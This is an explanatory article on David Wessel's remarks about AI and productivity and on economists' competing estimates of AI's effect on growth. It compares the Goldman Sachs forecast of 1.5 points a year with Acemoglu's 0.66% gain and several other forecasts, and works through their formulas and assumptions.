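# David Wessel and economists' competing estimates of AI's effect on growth

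## Who is David Wessel, and what has he said about AI and growth?

David Wessel (born 1954) is an American economics journalist who directs the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, D.C. According to Brookings, he joined in December 2013 after 30 years at The Wall Street Journal, where he became economics editor and wrote the weekly Capital column. He has shared two Pulitzer Prizes, for a Boston Globe series on racism in Boston and for Journal stories on corporate scandals. His books cover the Federal Reserve's response to the 2008 financial crisis, the federal budget, and a tax break for investors in poorer areas. He explains economic news on National Public Radio (NPR) and interviews economists and central bankers on stage at Brookings.

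Artificial intelligence now comes up in those conversations, and economists disagree widely about how much it will add to growth. At the high end, Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images and code) could raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, as Cornell Policy Review's *Will Artificial Intelligence Disrupt the Productivity Slump?* reports. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek also expected a marked acceleration, in Brookings' *Machines of mind*. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated a gain of roughly 0.07 percentage points a year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Wessel has not laid out this whole range himself in any known article, broadcast or talk.

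Brookings has brought some of these economists together, with people other than Wessel as hosts. Korinek moderated its webinar *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with Acemoglu on the panel. Janice Eberly and Jón Steinsson, who edit Brookings' journal of economic research, host the podcast that covered AI, job losses and productivity (Brookings, 2026). Wessel's own remarks come from various interviews, the earliest from five years before ChatGPT's release.

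### The missing productivity of 2017

In July 2017 Wessel went on NPR's *Morning Edition* to explain why growth in US labor productivity, the economic output per hour worked, had been so weak. In the transcript, WFAE's *Why Weak Productivity Growth Matters To The Economy* (2017), he calls the weakness a conundrum. New technology was everywhere, he said, giving the iPhone as an example, but it was not making the production of goods and services more efficient the way the internet had in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The slowdown had lasted about a decade and had begun before the 2007–09 recession, so the recession alone could not explain it. He said experts thought the economy could grow at about 2% a year. Faster growth would require productivity growth like that of the late 1990s or the decades after the Second World War.

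Wessel had written about the question before, in *Prosperity: The Coming 20-Year Boom and What It Means for You*, a 1998 book with the reporter Bob Davis.

On the radio, Wessel contrasted two groups of economists. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was gloomy about the future and argued that the internet and the iPhone had mattered less to the economy than electricity or motorized transport. Dan Sichel and Lee Branstetter were much more optimistic. They argued that official data missed some of the innovation and investment then under way, and that this innovation and investment would soon lead to more efficient health care, smarter robots and better online learning. Wessel said the optimists had "kind of cheered" him. He gave no growth figure for either group.

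This is the closest he comes to comparing rival forecasts, and it concerns the technology of 2017, but the disagreement has carried over to generative AI. If Gordon is right, a new technology can be impressive but still too weak to have much effect on the whole economy. Sichel and Branstetter argue that weak figures prove little, because the gains arrive late and the statistics miss part of them.

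The interviewer, Steve Inskeep, also asked whether higher productivity might leave people worse off, with one worker doing what ten had done. Wessel replied that mechanized farming destroyed jobs, but people found work elsewhere, and as wages rose they spent more and created demand for other things. He left open whether robots and AI would make this time different. He added, citing the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, that growth is sometimes not enough, and that people and places hit by rapid change need help such as better job training.

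### Questioning the Federal Reserve's vice chair

By early 2026 the decade of weak productivity growth seemed to be over. On February 6 Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), gave the closing speech at a conference on inflation, and Wessel questioned him afterwards. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Supply-Side Factors and Inflation* (2026), Jefferson said that business-sector productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. It grew by 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle.

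Jefferson had several explanations. Many firms turned to labor-saving technology early in the pandemic, when workers were scarce, and that gain may not recur. The surge in new businesses, disproportionately in high-tech industries, could have a more lasting effect, since new firms tend to adopt more efficient ways of working. AI might already be having some effect, he said, although most economists expect the bulk of its gains to come later. He expected tariffs to slow productivity growth and deregulation to help it, but thought it too soon to say which would have the larger effect.

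Wessel asked what all this meant for interest rates. He described one view, that AI will make productivity grow faster, so the economy can supply more and the Fed can allow stronger demand without causing inflation. But he picked out two points in Jefferson's speech that complicate this. People who expect to be richer may start spending now, before the extra output exists, and Wessel suggested that a rising stock market might have the same effect. Faster productivity growth would also raise the neutral rate, which is the interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. Wessel asked why higher productivity growth would lead the Fed to have higher rates rather than lower ones.

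The speech had already given most of the answer. Households save less when they expect higher incomes, and firms want to invest more when each new machine or data center yields more. Lower saving and higher demand for investment raise the interest rate that balances the two, at least for a time. In reply to Wessel, Jefferson added that the pace of wage growth consistent with the Fed's 2% inflation target is 2% plus productivity growth. If productivity grows 1.5% a year, wages can rise 3.5% a year while the labor cost of each unit of output rises only 2%; with 2.2% productivity growth, wages can rise 4.2%. Households spend more when their real wages grow faster, so the Fed has to set a higher rate to stay neutral.

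Jefferson also thought AI could push inflation up temporarily, even if it succeeds in the end, because the boom in building data centers adds to demand at once while any gain in supply may take years. Neither man forecast how large AI's effect will be, and none of this reasoning requires such a forecast.

A Bloomberg News reporter in the audience asked how much of the rise in productivity Jefferson attributed to AI. Wessel relayed a gentler version, asking whether anything besides AI was driving productivity growth. Jefferson answered the reporter's original question, saying he did not know, and pointed again to new businesses, especially in technology. His caution is consistent with the dates, since the period covered by the 2.2% average starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and generative AI was not in widespread use for roughly half of it.

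### "How quickly"

Wessel made his plainest statement about AI and productivity on April 15, 2026, while chairing a short panel on the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI. He opened by saying that he was definitely not one of the experts. The transcript is Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

He quoted findings from the index that employment had fallen among young software developers, but that large-scale job losses had not appeared. A third of organizations expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected no change. He noted that many small studies found great potential for productivity, though the gains might be absent in some places. He asked how much AI was affecting the workforce today.

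Ray Perrault, a computer scientist who co-chairs the index's steering committee, said that recent graduates were clearly finding it harder to get jobs, but that AI might not have caused every layoff blamed on it. Some companies had hired too many people in the pandemic, and some preferred to spend their money on hardware. The evidence was mixed, but Wessel drew a more definite conclusion from the report. He thought AI was "highly likely to increase productivity over time", and that the challenge was to work out how quickly the gains would come and the technology would spread, because the speed greatly affects how many workers it dislocates.

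Wessel was interpreting someone else's report there, and he judged only the direction of AI's effect. He gave no growth rate and cited none of the economists who have published one. Gordon could accept the statement without changing his mind, because it is consistent with a small gain.

The other panelist, Sharat Raghavan, who leads economic research at LinkedIn, was cautious about the size of AI's effect. Researchers have plenty of data on task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could perform or speed up. But AI that can do a task is not necessarily more productive at it than a person, he said, and a job also depends on how its tasks fit together. In LinkedIn's figures, hiring followed a very similar pattern in occupations with high and low exposure. Raghavan found it hard to separate AI's effect from that of the wider economy, or from employers' uncertainty about what AI will be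 able to do.

An audience member then brought up the Solow paradox, named for the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Managers had needed years to learn what computers were good for, and the questioner asked how far managers' hopes for AI were running ahead of their understanding of it. Wessel summarized the question as "How long is the gap?" Because time was short, he told the panelists to choose among the questions, and neither answered that one.

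### What an extra point of growth is worth

The competing forecasts use a handful of measures that are easy to confuse. The explainer *How will AI affect productivity?*, which Brookings issued in May 2024, starts from labor productivity. It put recent US growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year, against more than 3% in the early 2000s. Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP): the output growth left over after counting growth in labor and capital. They use it as a measure of technical progress. Leaving aside changes in workers' education and skills, the two fit together like this:

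growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of all income and firms increase the equipment behind each hour of work by 3% a year, output per hour grows by 1% a year even without technical progress. A boom in data centers can lift labor productivity in this way before AI has improved how anyone works. The distinction also matters for comparing forecasts, because Goldman Sachs forecast labor productivity and Acemoglu forecast TFP. The same technology usually raises labor productivity more than TFP, since it also encourages firms to invest. The difference in measures explains part of the gap between 1.5 and 0.07, but nowhere near all of it.

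Both figures are in percentage points, the unit for differences between rates. If growth goes from 1.5% to 3% a year, it rises by 1.5 percentage points, although the rate has doubled. An extra 1.5 points a year, compounded over ten years, leaves output about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been, with the same hours of work. An extra 0.07 points leaves it about 0.7% higher. In an economy of $25 trillion, the explainer's figure for the United States, those gains would be roughly $4 trillion and $175 billion a year.

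Growth after the tenth year depends on the kind of gain. A level effect is a one-time rise in productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly rate. The working paper *Generative AI at the crossroads* gives the light bulb as an example of a level effect: growth sped up while people were adopting it, and the effect faded once everyone had one, though output per hour stayed permanently higher. The journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), names two types of innovation whose effects on growth last much longer. One is the general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The other is the invention that improves the process of inventing, as the microscope did for science.

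The table starts output per hour at 100 and lets it grow by 1.5% a year, with and without the extra growth.

| Extra growth per year | After 10 years | After 20 years, if the extra growth stops at year 10 | After 20 years, if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116.1 | 134.7 | 134.7 |
| 0.07 points | 116.9 | 135.6 | 136.6 |
| 1.5 points | 134.4 | 156.0 | 180.6 |

In the bottom row, output per hour in year 20 is 16% above the path without AI if AI has a level effect, the same as in year 10, and 34% above it if AI has a growth effect. The two cases give identical figures for the first ten years, so a ten-year forecast like Goldman Sachs's is compatible with either.

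## Why do Baily, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Goldman Sachs expect large gains?

In *Machines of mind*, published by Brookings in May 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek explain why they expect AI to have both a level effect and a growth effect. AI makes people who work with information more productive, which raises output once (the level effect). Some of these people invent things or put inventions to use, so their extra productivity also speeds up later progress (the growth effect). In a forecast published two months earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs counted only one-time gains.

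### An 18% gain, then faster growth

For the one-time gain, the three authors used Hulten's theorem, the result that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by that saving times the part's share of GDP. They supposed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive on average, and that cognitive work accounts for about 60% of the economy, measured by the wages paid for it:

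0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

Productivity and output end up 18% higher after "a decade or two". That adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth if it takes ten years, but only 0.8 if it takes twenty. The authors offered both inputs as an illustration. Acemoglu applies the same theorem with much smaller numbers.

The evidence in 2023 was thin but encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that call-center workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained more than 30%. Customers were happier and fewer workers quit. The assistant seems to have passed on know-how that workers had previously learned only on the job. Other researchers found that programmers could write code up to twice as fast with an AI tool, and that people could finish many writing tasks in half the time. Korinek tried 25 uses of language models and put the gain for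 economists at 10–20%. An average gain of 30% is about double the gain in the call center, which is the best evidence from a real workplace, and well below the gains in coding and writing. That average also has to hold across all cognitive work, including the work of doctors and lawyers, and the studies covered only a small part of this work.

The growth effect begins with a simple proportion. If productivity grows 2% a year and the people behind that growth become 20% more productive, it grows 2.4% a year instead. After ten years the economy is about 4% larger than it would have been. (The essay has 5%, which is the gain as a share of the economy's starting size.)

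For their 20-year projection, however, the authors added a full percentage point to the 1.5% annual growth that the Congressional Budget Office projected. The table compounds their assumptions, starting from 100.

| Path | Output per hour after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5% growth a year | 135 |
| The same, plus an 18% gain in the first ten years | 159 |
| The same, plus one extra point of growth every year | 193 |

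The authors call the output in the last row a near doubling. More than half of the gain over the first row comes from the extra percentage point of growth, which the essay supports less well than the 18%. The authors assume that growth rises in proportion to the productivity of the people behind innovation, so going from 1.5% to 2.5% requires those people to become 67% more productive. If they become 20% more productive, growth rises only to 1.8%, and output per hour reaches 169.

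The authors also expected delays. Firms have to retrain people and reorganize work before they benefit from a new technology, and measured productivity can fall in the meantime, a pattern that Brynjolfsson and others call the productivity J-curve. Electricity and the first computers took decades to have much effect. The authors thought generative AI might spread faster, because people can use it in plain language over an internet connection they already have. But they warned that statistics would miss some of the gain. For some knowledge work, statisticians assume that output rises in line with hours worked, so their figures can't show any growth in productivity. These points are reasonable, but they make the forecast hard to refute, because weak data in the early years would fit it too.

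### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points a year

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues set out the Goldman Sachs forecast in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, dated March 26, 2023. They started from O*NET, a US database of what people do in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could automate 13 of its 39 types of work activity, including processing information, scheduling and keeping records. They assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4 on the database's seven-point difficulty scale, where reviewing a budget is level 4 and studying international tax law is level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labor. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks. The share was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 4% in maintenance.

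To get from tasks to productivity, they sorted occupations by exposure. Where AI could do at least half of the work, they assumed it would replace workers, which affected 7% of employment. Another 63% of employment was in occupations where AI could do 10–49% of the work, and there they expected it to help people rather than replace them. They then added up three effects:

- Firms save the labor costs of the workers they replace.
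- Most of those workers find new jobs that are slightly less productive.
- The workers whom AI helps become more productive at about the rate that earlier studies had found in firms using AI, typically 2–3 percentage points a year.

Together, these gains come to about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Most of that comes from workers whom AI helps rather than replaces, since the gain would still be 1.2 points if AI replaced nobody. The estimate for these workers is based on studies of older kinds of AI, and the firms that adopted AI first may have been growing faster anyway.

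The ten-year forecast starts when roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in 2023. The economists based this timing on the productivity booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Each boom began about 20 years after the invention, when about half of businesses used it, and added around 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. Their own estimate for AI is strikingly close to this, but two booms are not many to generalize from.

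They acknowledged that different assumptions could change the result considerably. The gain falls to 0.3 points a year if AI can handle only tasks up to level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and is 2.9 points if it reaches level 6. If the gains take 20 years instead of ten, the yearly figure halves. They thought the effects too uncertain to include in the bank's main economic forecasts.

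Goldman Sachs economists have also published several easily confused figures for GDP and productivity. In March 2023 they expected AI to raise world GDP by 7%. A later Goldman Sachs article gives a figure of up to 15%, also for the world. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes another Goldman passage that gives 15% for the United States.

| Figure | Region and date | Meaning |
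|---|---|---|
| 7% | World, March 2023 | Rise in annual GDP over a ten-year period, worth almost $7 trillion |
| Up to 15% | World, later article | Long-run rise in GDP, if displaced workers find other jobs and there is enough capital |
| 15% | United States, valued in 2024 dollars | Rise in the level of productivity over about ten years, worth about $4.5 trillion a year |
| 0.4 points | United States, later article | Addition to yearly GDP growth by 2034, after allowing for overlap with existing trends |

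The 15% for the United States is roughly the same as the original forecast, because 1.5 points a year compounds to 16% in ten years. The 0.4 points reflect a change in how the economists used that forecast. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote both the 2023 report and the later one, explained that the usual growth forecasts already assume a steady flow of new technology, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of it twice. Underlying productivity growth also tends to slow as countries develop. They expected AI to start measurably affecting US GDP in 2027. A year after the original forecast, Briggs said in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he did not expect a big impact on productivity until firms used AI much more in their regular work.

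The high estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek called Goldman's 7% reasonable, and according to Cunningham, economists at the Bank for International Settlements then assumed 1.5 points a year, citing both works.

### How Baily's and Korinek's views have moved

Baily became more cautious about numbers. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, the September 2025 version of his paper with David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, examines whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The dynamo, which turns motion into electricity, is the paper's example of a general-purpose technology. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central steam engine. Electric motors saved energy at first, and then factory owners found they could rearrange the whole building, which raised productivity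 again.

The economists find substantial evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. They also look at patents, companies' calls with investors and the topics people ask AI about, and conclude that it improves the process of invention, as the microscope did. These findings support the growth effect described in *Machines of mind* but give little indication of its size. The economists' list of past general-purpose technologies runs from writing and the waterwheel to the computer, and these surely did not all add the same amount to growth.

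They give no growth forecast of their own. They cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. They concede that the technology may matter no more than earlier information technology, whose effects are already in the growth trend. They add that even revolutionary technologies have usually taken a long time to spread through the economy.

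In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider much more powerful AI that becomes able to perform every task people can, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines become able to perform steadily more demanding tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year, much as it has in the past. If they take over all tasks within 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18% a year.

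The 18% comes from a short formula. Once machines can do everything, people are no longer scarce, and firms can expand output simply by building more machines. Korinek and Suh assume that a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and that 10% of machines wear out each year. They set households' impatience at 4% a year and their reluctance to postpone spending at 2:

growth = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

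By the same formulas, households save 56% of output. If they saved only 20%, their savings would just replace worn-out machines, and output would not grow. The 18% does not include faster innovation, since technology other than automation stays fixed. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research too, output can approach infinity within a finite time. Growth eventually stops if they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals.

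Wages collapse in the 18% scenario, because a worker can earn no more than a machine doing the same job. Cunningham puts the fall at about 85%. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year timetable from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. They did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is, so the 18% figure is not a forecast, unlike Goldman's 1.5 points.

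### The tasks that AI leaves undone

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that growth will speed up much more slowly than such scenarios imply. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if AI can write software instantly, people still have to decide what it should do, test it and persuade customers to use it, and those steps limit how fast production can grow.

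How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose AI takes over tasks worth a share *s* of GDP and performs them infinitely well, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

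Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and let AI take over a third of the economy, or roughly half of the work people are paid for. They report that output rises by only 18%, though the formula gives nearly 19%. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek got the same 18% by assuming that 60% of the economy becomes just 30% more productive. The two results are compatible, because putting their numbers into the weak-link model still gives a gain of about 15%. Weak links have little effect on the gain from moderate improvements to many tasks. They reduce the gain much more when AI becomes superb at some tasks and doesn't improve others.

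The result depends heavily on σ. The same third of the economy raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with AI speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A weakness of the historical part of this work is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic.

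Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. He objects that new ideas in their model spread across all tasks by a fixed rule, while firms have a strong reason to direct research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot show AI improving itself. AI could also change how easily researchers build on earlier work, which Jones and Tonetti set from past experience. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms can multiply much faster than the human workforce grows. He concedes that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

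The point about directed research seems strongest, since the tasks that delay everything else are also the most profitable to automate. Digital workers may change less than they appear to, because machines in the model can already replace people within a task. What matters is how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones mainly about timing. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and reports 13% as the figure in Jones's fastest scenario.

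Korinek and Suh also assume weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5. They reach 18% because machines take over every task within 20 years in their model, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once that happens. The two sides differ mostly over how long the last tasks will take to automate. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires AI to automate the vast majority of weak links.

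### AI's part in AI research

AI companies offer the most direct test so far of whether AI speeds up innovation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company published the figure in September (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

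By a rough calculation, the same researchers could get about 35% more done if the work that Claude led took no human time and human time were the only limit. That is more than the 20% in the example in *Machines of mind* but well below the 67% needed for an extra point of growth. Supervision takes time, so the gain from that work may be smaller, though Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's August risk report suggests a similar range. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company found its AI research significantly faster with AI's help but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

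AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next, which Jones gives as an example of a weak link. Anthropic tested this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI takes over such decisions completely, something else will limit progress. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme future Anthropic describes, AI improves itself and computing power is the only limit.

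This work is also far harder than the level-4 tasks in Goldman's main forecast, so it supports the upper part of Goldman's range once firms adopt AI widely. The evidence is much less direct for the economy as a whole, because an AI company has unusually good access to AI, staff who know how to use it, and research that consists largely of code. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek thought managers, who bring new ideas into everyday production, might matter even more for growth than scientists. A hospital or builder still has to reorganize its work before faster research makes it more productive.

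## Why does Acemoglu estimate a productivity gain below one percent in ten years?

Daron Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, as Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek did to reach their 18% gain, but with much smaller numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that within ten years AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by 14.4%, raising total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66%. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's gain is 27 times as large, mainly because they assume that AI affects 60% of the economy, 13 times Acemoglu's share.

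Acemoglu counts only the gains from AI taking over some existing tasks and helping people do others. He leaves out new tasks that AI might create, though he discusses them separately. He also leaves out faster science, because he does not expect large advances of that kind within ten years. His figure therefore covers only a rise in the level of productivity and excludes the growth effect described in *Machines of mind*.

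### Three numbers multiplied together

The theorem is named for the economist Charles Hulten. Suppose restaurants produce 4% of GDP and find a way to cut their costs by 10%. The economy can then produce what it did before with 0.4% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.4%. For AI, the calculation is:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

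0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

All three numbers come from other people's research. For task exposure, Acemoglu used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 help them judge how much of each task AI could do. He weighted each occupation by its share of US wages and found that AI could do 19.9% of the work. The ratings include no estimate of when AI will do this work or how much money it will save.

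The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, the software that interprets images. They estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu assumed the same share for every kind of AI.

Acemoglu estimates a 27% saving in labor costs by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, the call-center assistant raised productivity by 14%, and in the other, ChatGPT made people about 40% faster at professional writing. Labor makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks in question, so the total saving is 14.4%.

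Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI tool. In an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), he said that the programming task was notably simple and that the tool had been trained extensively for it. Including the experiment would raise the average labor saving to about 36% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

Some sources give 0.71% instead of 0.66%. The higher figure seems to come from a draft that circulated in the spring of 2024. Acemoglu was using 0.66% by June, and the journal version has the same number.

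### Hard tasks, GDP and welfare

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task there is a clear measure of success, as when a customer's problem goes away. In a hard task the right decision depends on context and nobody can readily score the result, so AI has to learn by copying people, and he expects it to do little better than they do. He classed at most 73% of the exposed work as easy and supposed that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest:

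0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%

He calls these assumptions speculative, but they matter less than they might seem to, since removing them adds only 0.13 percentage points.

GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest in equipment. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93–1.16% over the ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, it rises by up to 1.4–1.56%. With the lower gain on hard tasks, GDP rises by 0.90%. Acemoglu points out that the additional investment does not by itself make people better off, because they have to consume less to fund it.

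Some new uses of AI could raise GDP while doing harm. Acemoglu's examples are deepfakes, addictive social media and the arms race between computer attackers and defenders. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. The calculation extrapolates from a study of Instagram and TikTok users, who would pay to use the apps if others use them but would prefer that nobody did. The result is a reason for caution about GDP as a measure of welfare, and it does not affect his 0.66% estimate of the productivity gain.

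### Changing one input at a time

The table changes Acemoglu's inputs and keeps his formula.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Labor saving of 36%, not 27% | 4.6% | 19.2% | 0.88% |
| Exposure of 40%, not 19.9% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
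| Labor saving of 36%, exposure of 40% and all exposed tasks worth automating | 40% | 19.2% | 7.7% |

Even if AI reduced the labor cost of the affected tasks to zero, TFP would rise by only 2.4%, because those tasks are such a small part of the economy. The forecast depends more on how many tasks firms find worth automating than on how much they save on each one. Acemoglu also multiplies his inputs together, so someone who is moderately more optimistic about each would get a much higher forecast.

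### Goldman's reply

Joseph Briggs, who worked on Goldman's original forecast, answered Acemoglu in the same Goldman Sachs report. Briggs assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of work tasks, while Acemoglu assumed 4.6%. Automating 25% of tasks at Acemoglu's cost saving would raise TFP by 3.6%. Goldman's forecast of a 15% rise in labor productivity corresponds to a TFP gain of 9.2%, so the share of tasks automated explains a lot of the gap but not all. Briggs broke down the difference between 0.5% and 9.2% as follows.

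| Goldman's assumption | Addition to the TFP gain |
|---|---|
| AI can do slightly more tasks | 0.3 points |
| Firms also automate tasks that are not worth automating today | 4.3 points |
| AI saves more on each task | 0.9 points |
| Workers who keep their jobs produce more | 0.8 points |
| Displaced workers find new jobs, and new tasks appear | 2.4 points |

Half of the gap comes from the second row, where Acemoglu used the 23% from computer vision. Briggs argued that new technologies usually become much cheaper, and that an AI application costs very little to reuse once it is built. He expected full automation of the exposed tasks to save several thousand dollars per worker per year, which gives firms a strong reason to keep trying. Acemoglu agreed that AI would become better and cheaper, but doubted that more data and computing power would make it so quickly. Jim Covello, Goldman's own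 head of equity research, doubted that costs would ever fall enough.

The second large item, at 2.4 points, is new work. Briggs cited research by David Autor and colleagues finding that 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Information technology created jobs such as web designer and indirectly raised demand for workers in health care and restaurants. Acemoglu replied in his interview that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies people choose to develop. Leaving new tasks out of the estimate amounts to assuming that AI will create none, which the history makes unlikely. But new occupations also appeared in decades when productivity grew slowly, so part of their contribution is already in the normal growth trend.

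Briggs was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many tasks are not worth automating now and may not be within ten years, and he accepted that the gains could come later than people commonly expect. Goldman forecast a 6.1% gain in GDP by 2034, compared with the 15% it expects after full adoption. Acemoglu's comparable figure is 0.9%. He, too, said that the two forecasts differ more over timing than over what the technology can ultimately do.

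Goldman has barely changed its estimates since. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Briggs and Sarah Dong still thought AI could automate 25% of work hours. In a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded that June, Briggs still expected a 15% rise in productivity.

### What others get from the same method

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applied Acemoglu's framework in September 2025 and found a possible mistake in his exposure figure. According to Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% and all of it. For convenience, they gave the groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu meant to count tasks where AI could do more than half the work, but he read the 50–90% group's score of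 0.5 as exactly half and so excluded the whole group.

Arnon put that group back and gave the 90–99% group a weight of 95% instead of 75%. These changes raise exposure from 20% to 40% of GDP, which alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3%. This objection seems stronger than most because it depends on what the ratings mean and doesn't require optimism about AI.

Arnon initially kept the 23%, however. He assumed that AI would affect just under 10% of GDP at first and about 15% after two decades, and that labor savings would grow from 25% to 40%. He also allowed for slow adoption, since earlier technologies such as the personal computer took about ten years to reach 40–50% of workers. Under these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. The effect peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades. The total gain in TFP and GDP is 1.5% in 2035,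 almost doubles over the next 20 years and reaches 3.7% in 2075. Like Acemoglu, Arnon left out new tasks and faster innovation.

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add 0.3–0.7 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. That compounds to 3–7%, roughly five to eleven times Acemoglu's gain. The estimated gains in the other G7 economies are smaller than in the United States, by as much as half.

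In a related policy brief, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted Acemoglu's framework to individual industries. They combined the savings found in experiments with each industry's exposure to AI and with scenarios of slow, moderate and fast adoption. Adoption alone cannot explain their higher figures, because even if firms automated every exposed task, Acemoglu's other two inputs would give only 2.9%, slightly below the bottom of the OECD range. The OECD economists must also be assuming more exposure or larger gains.

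They do allow for one effect that holds growth back. Industries with fast productivity growth have tended to shrink as a share of GDP, because their prices fall and they need fewer workers. Conversable Economist quotes their comparison with the information technology boom, which raised US TFP growth by up to 1–1.5 points a year in the decade from the mid-1990s. Even their best case for AI is about half that.

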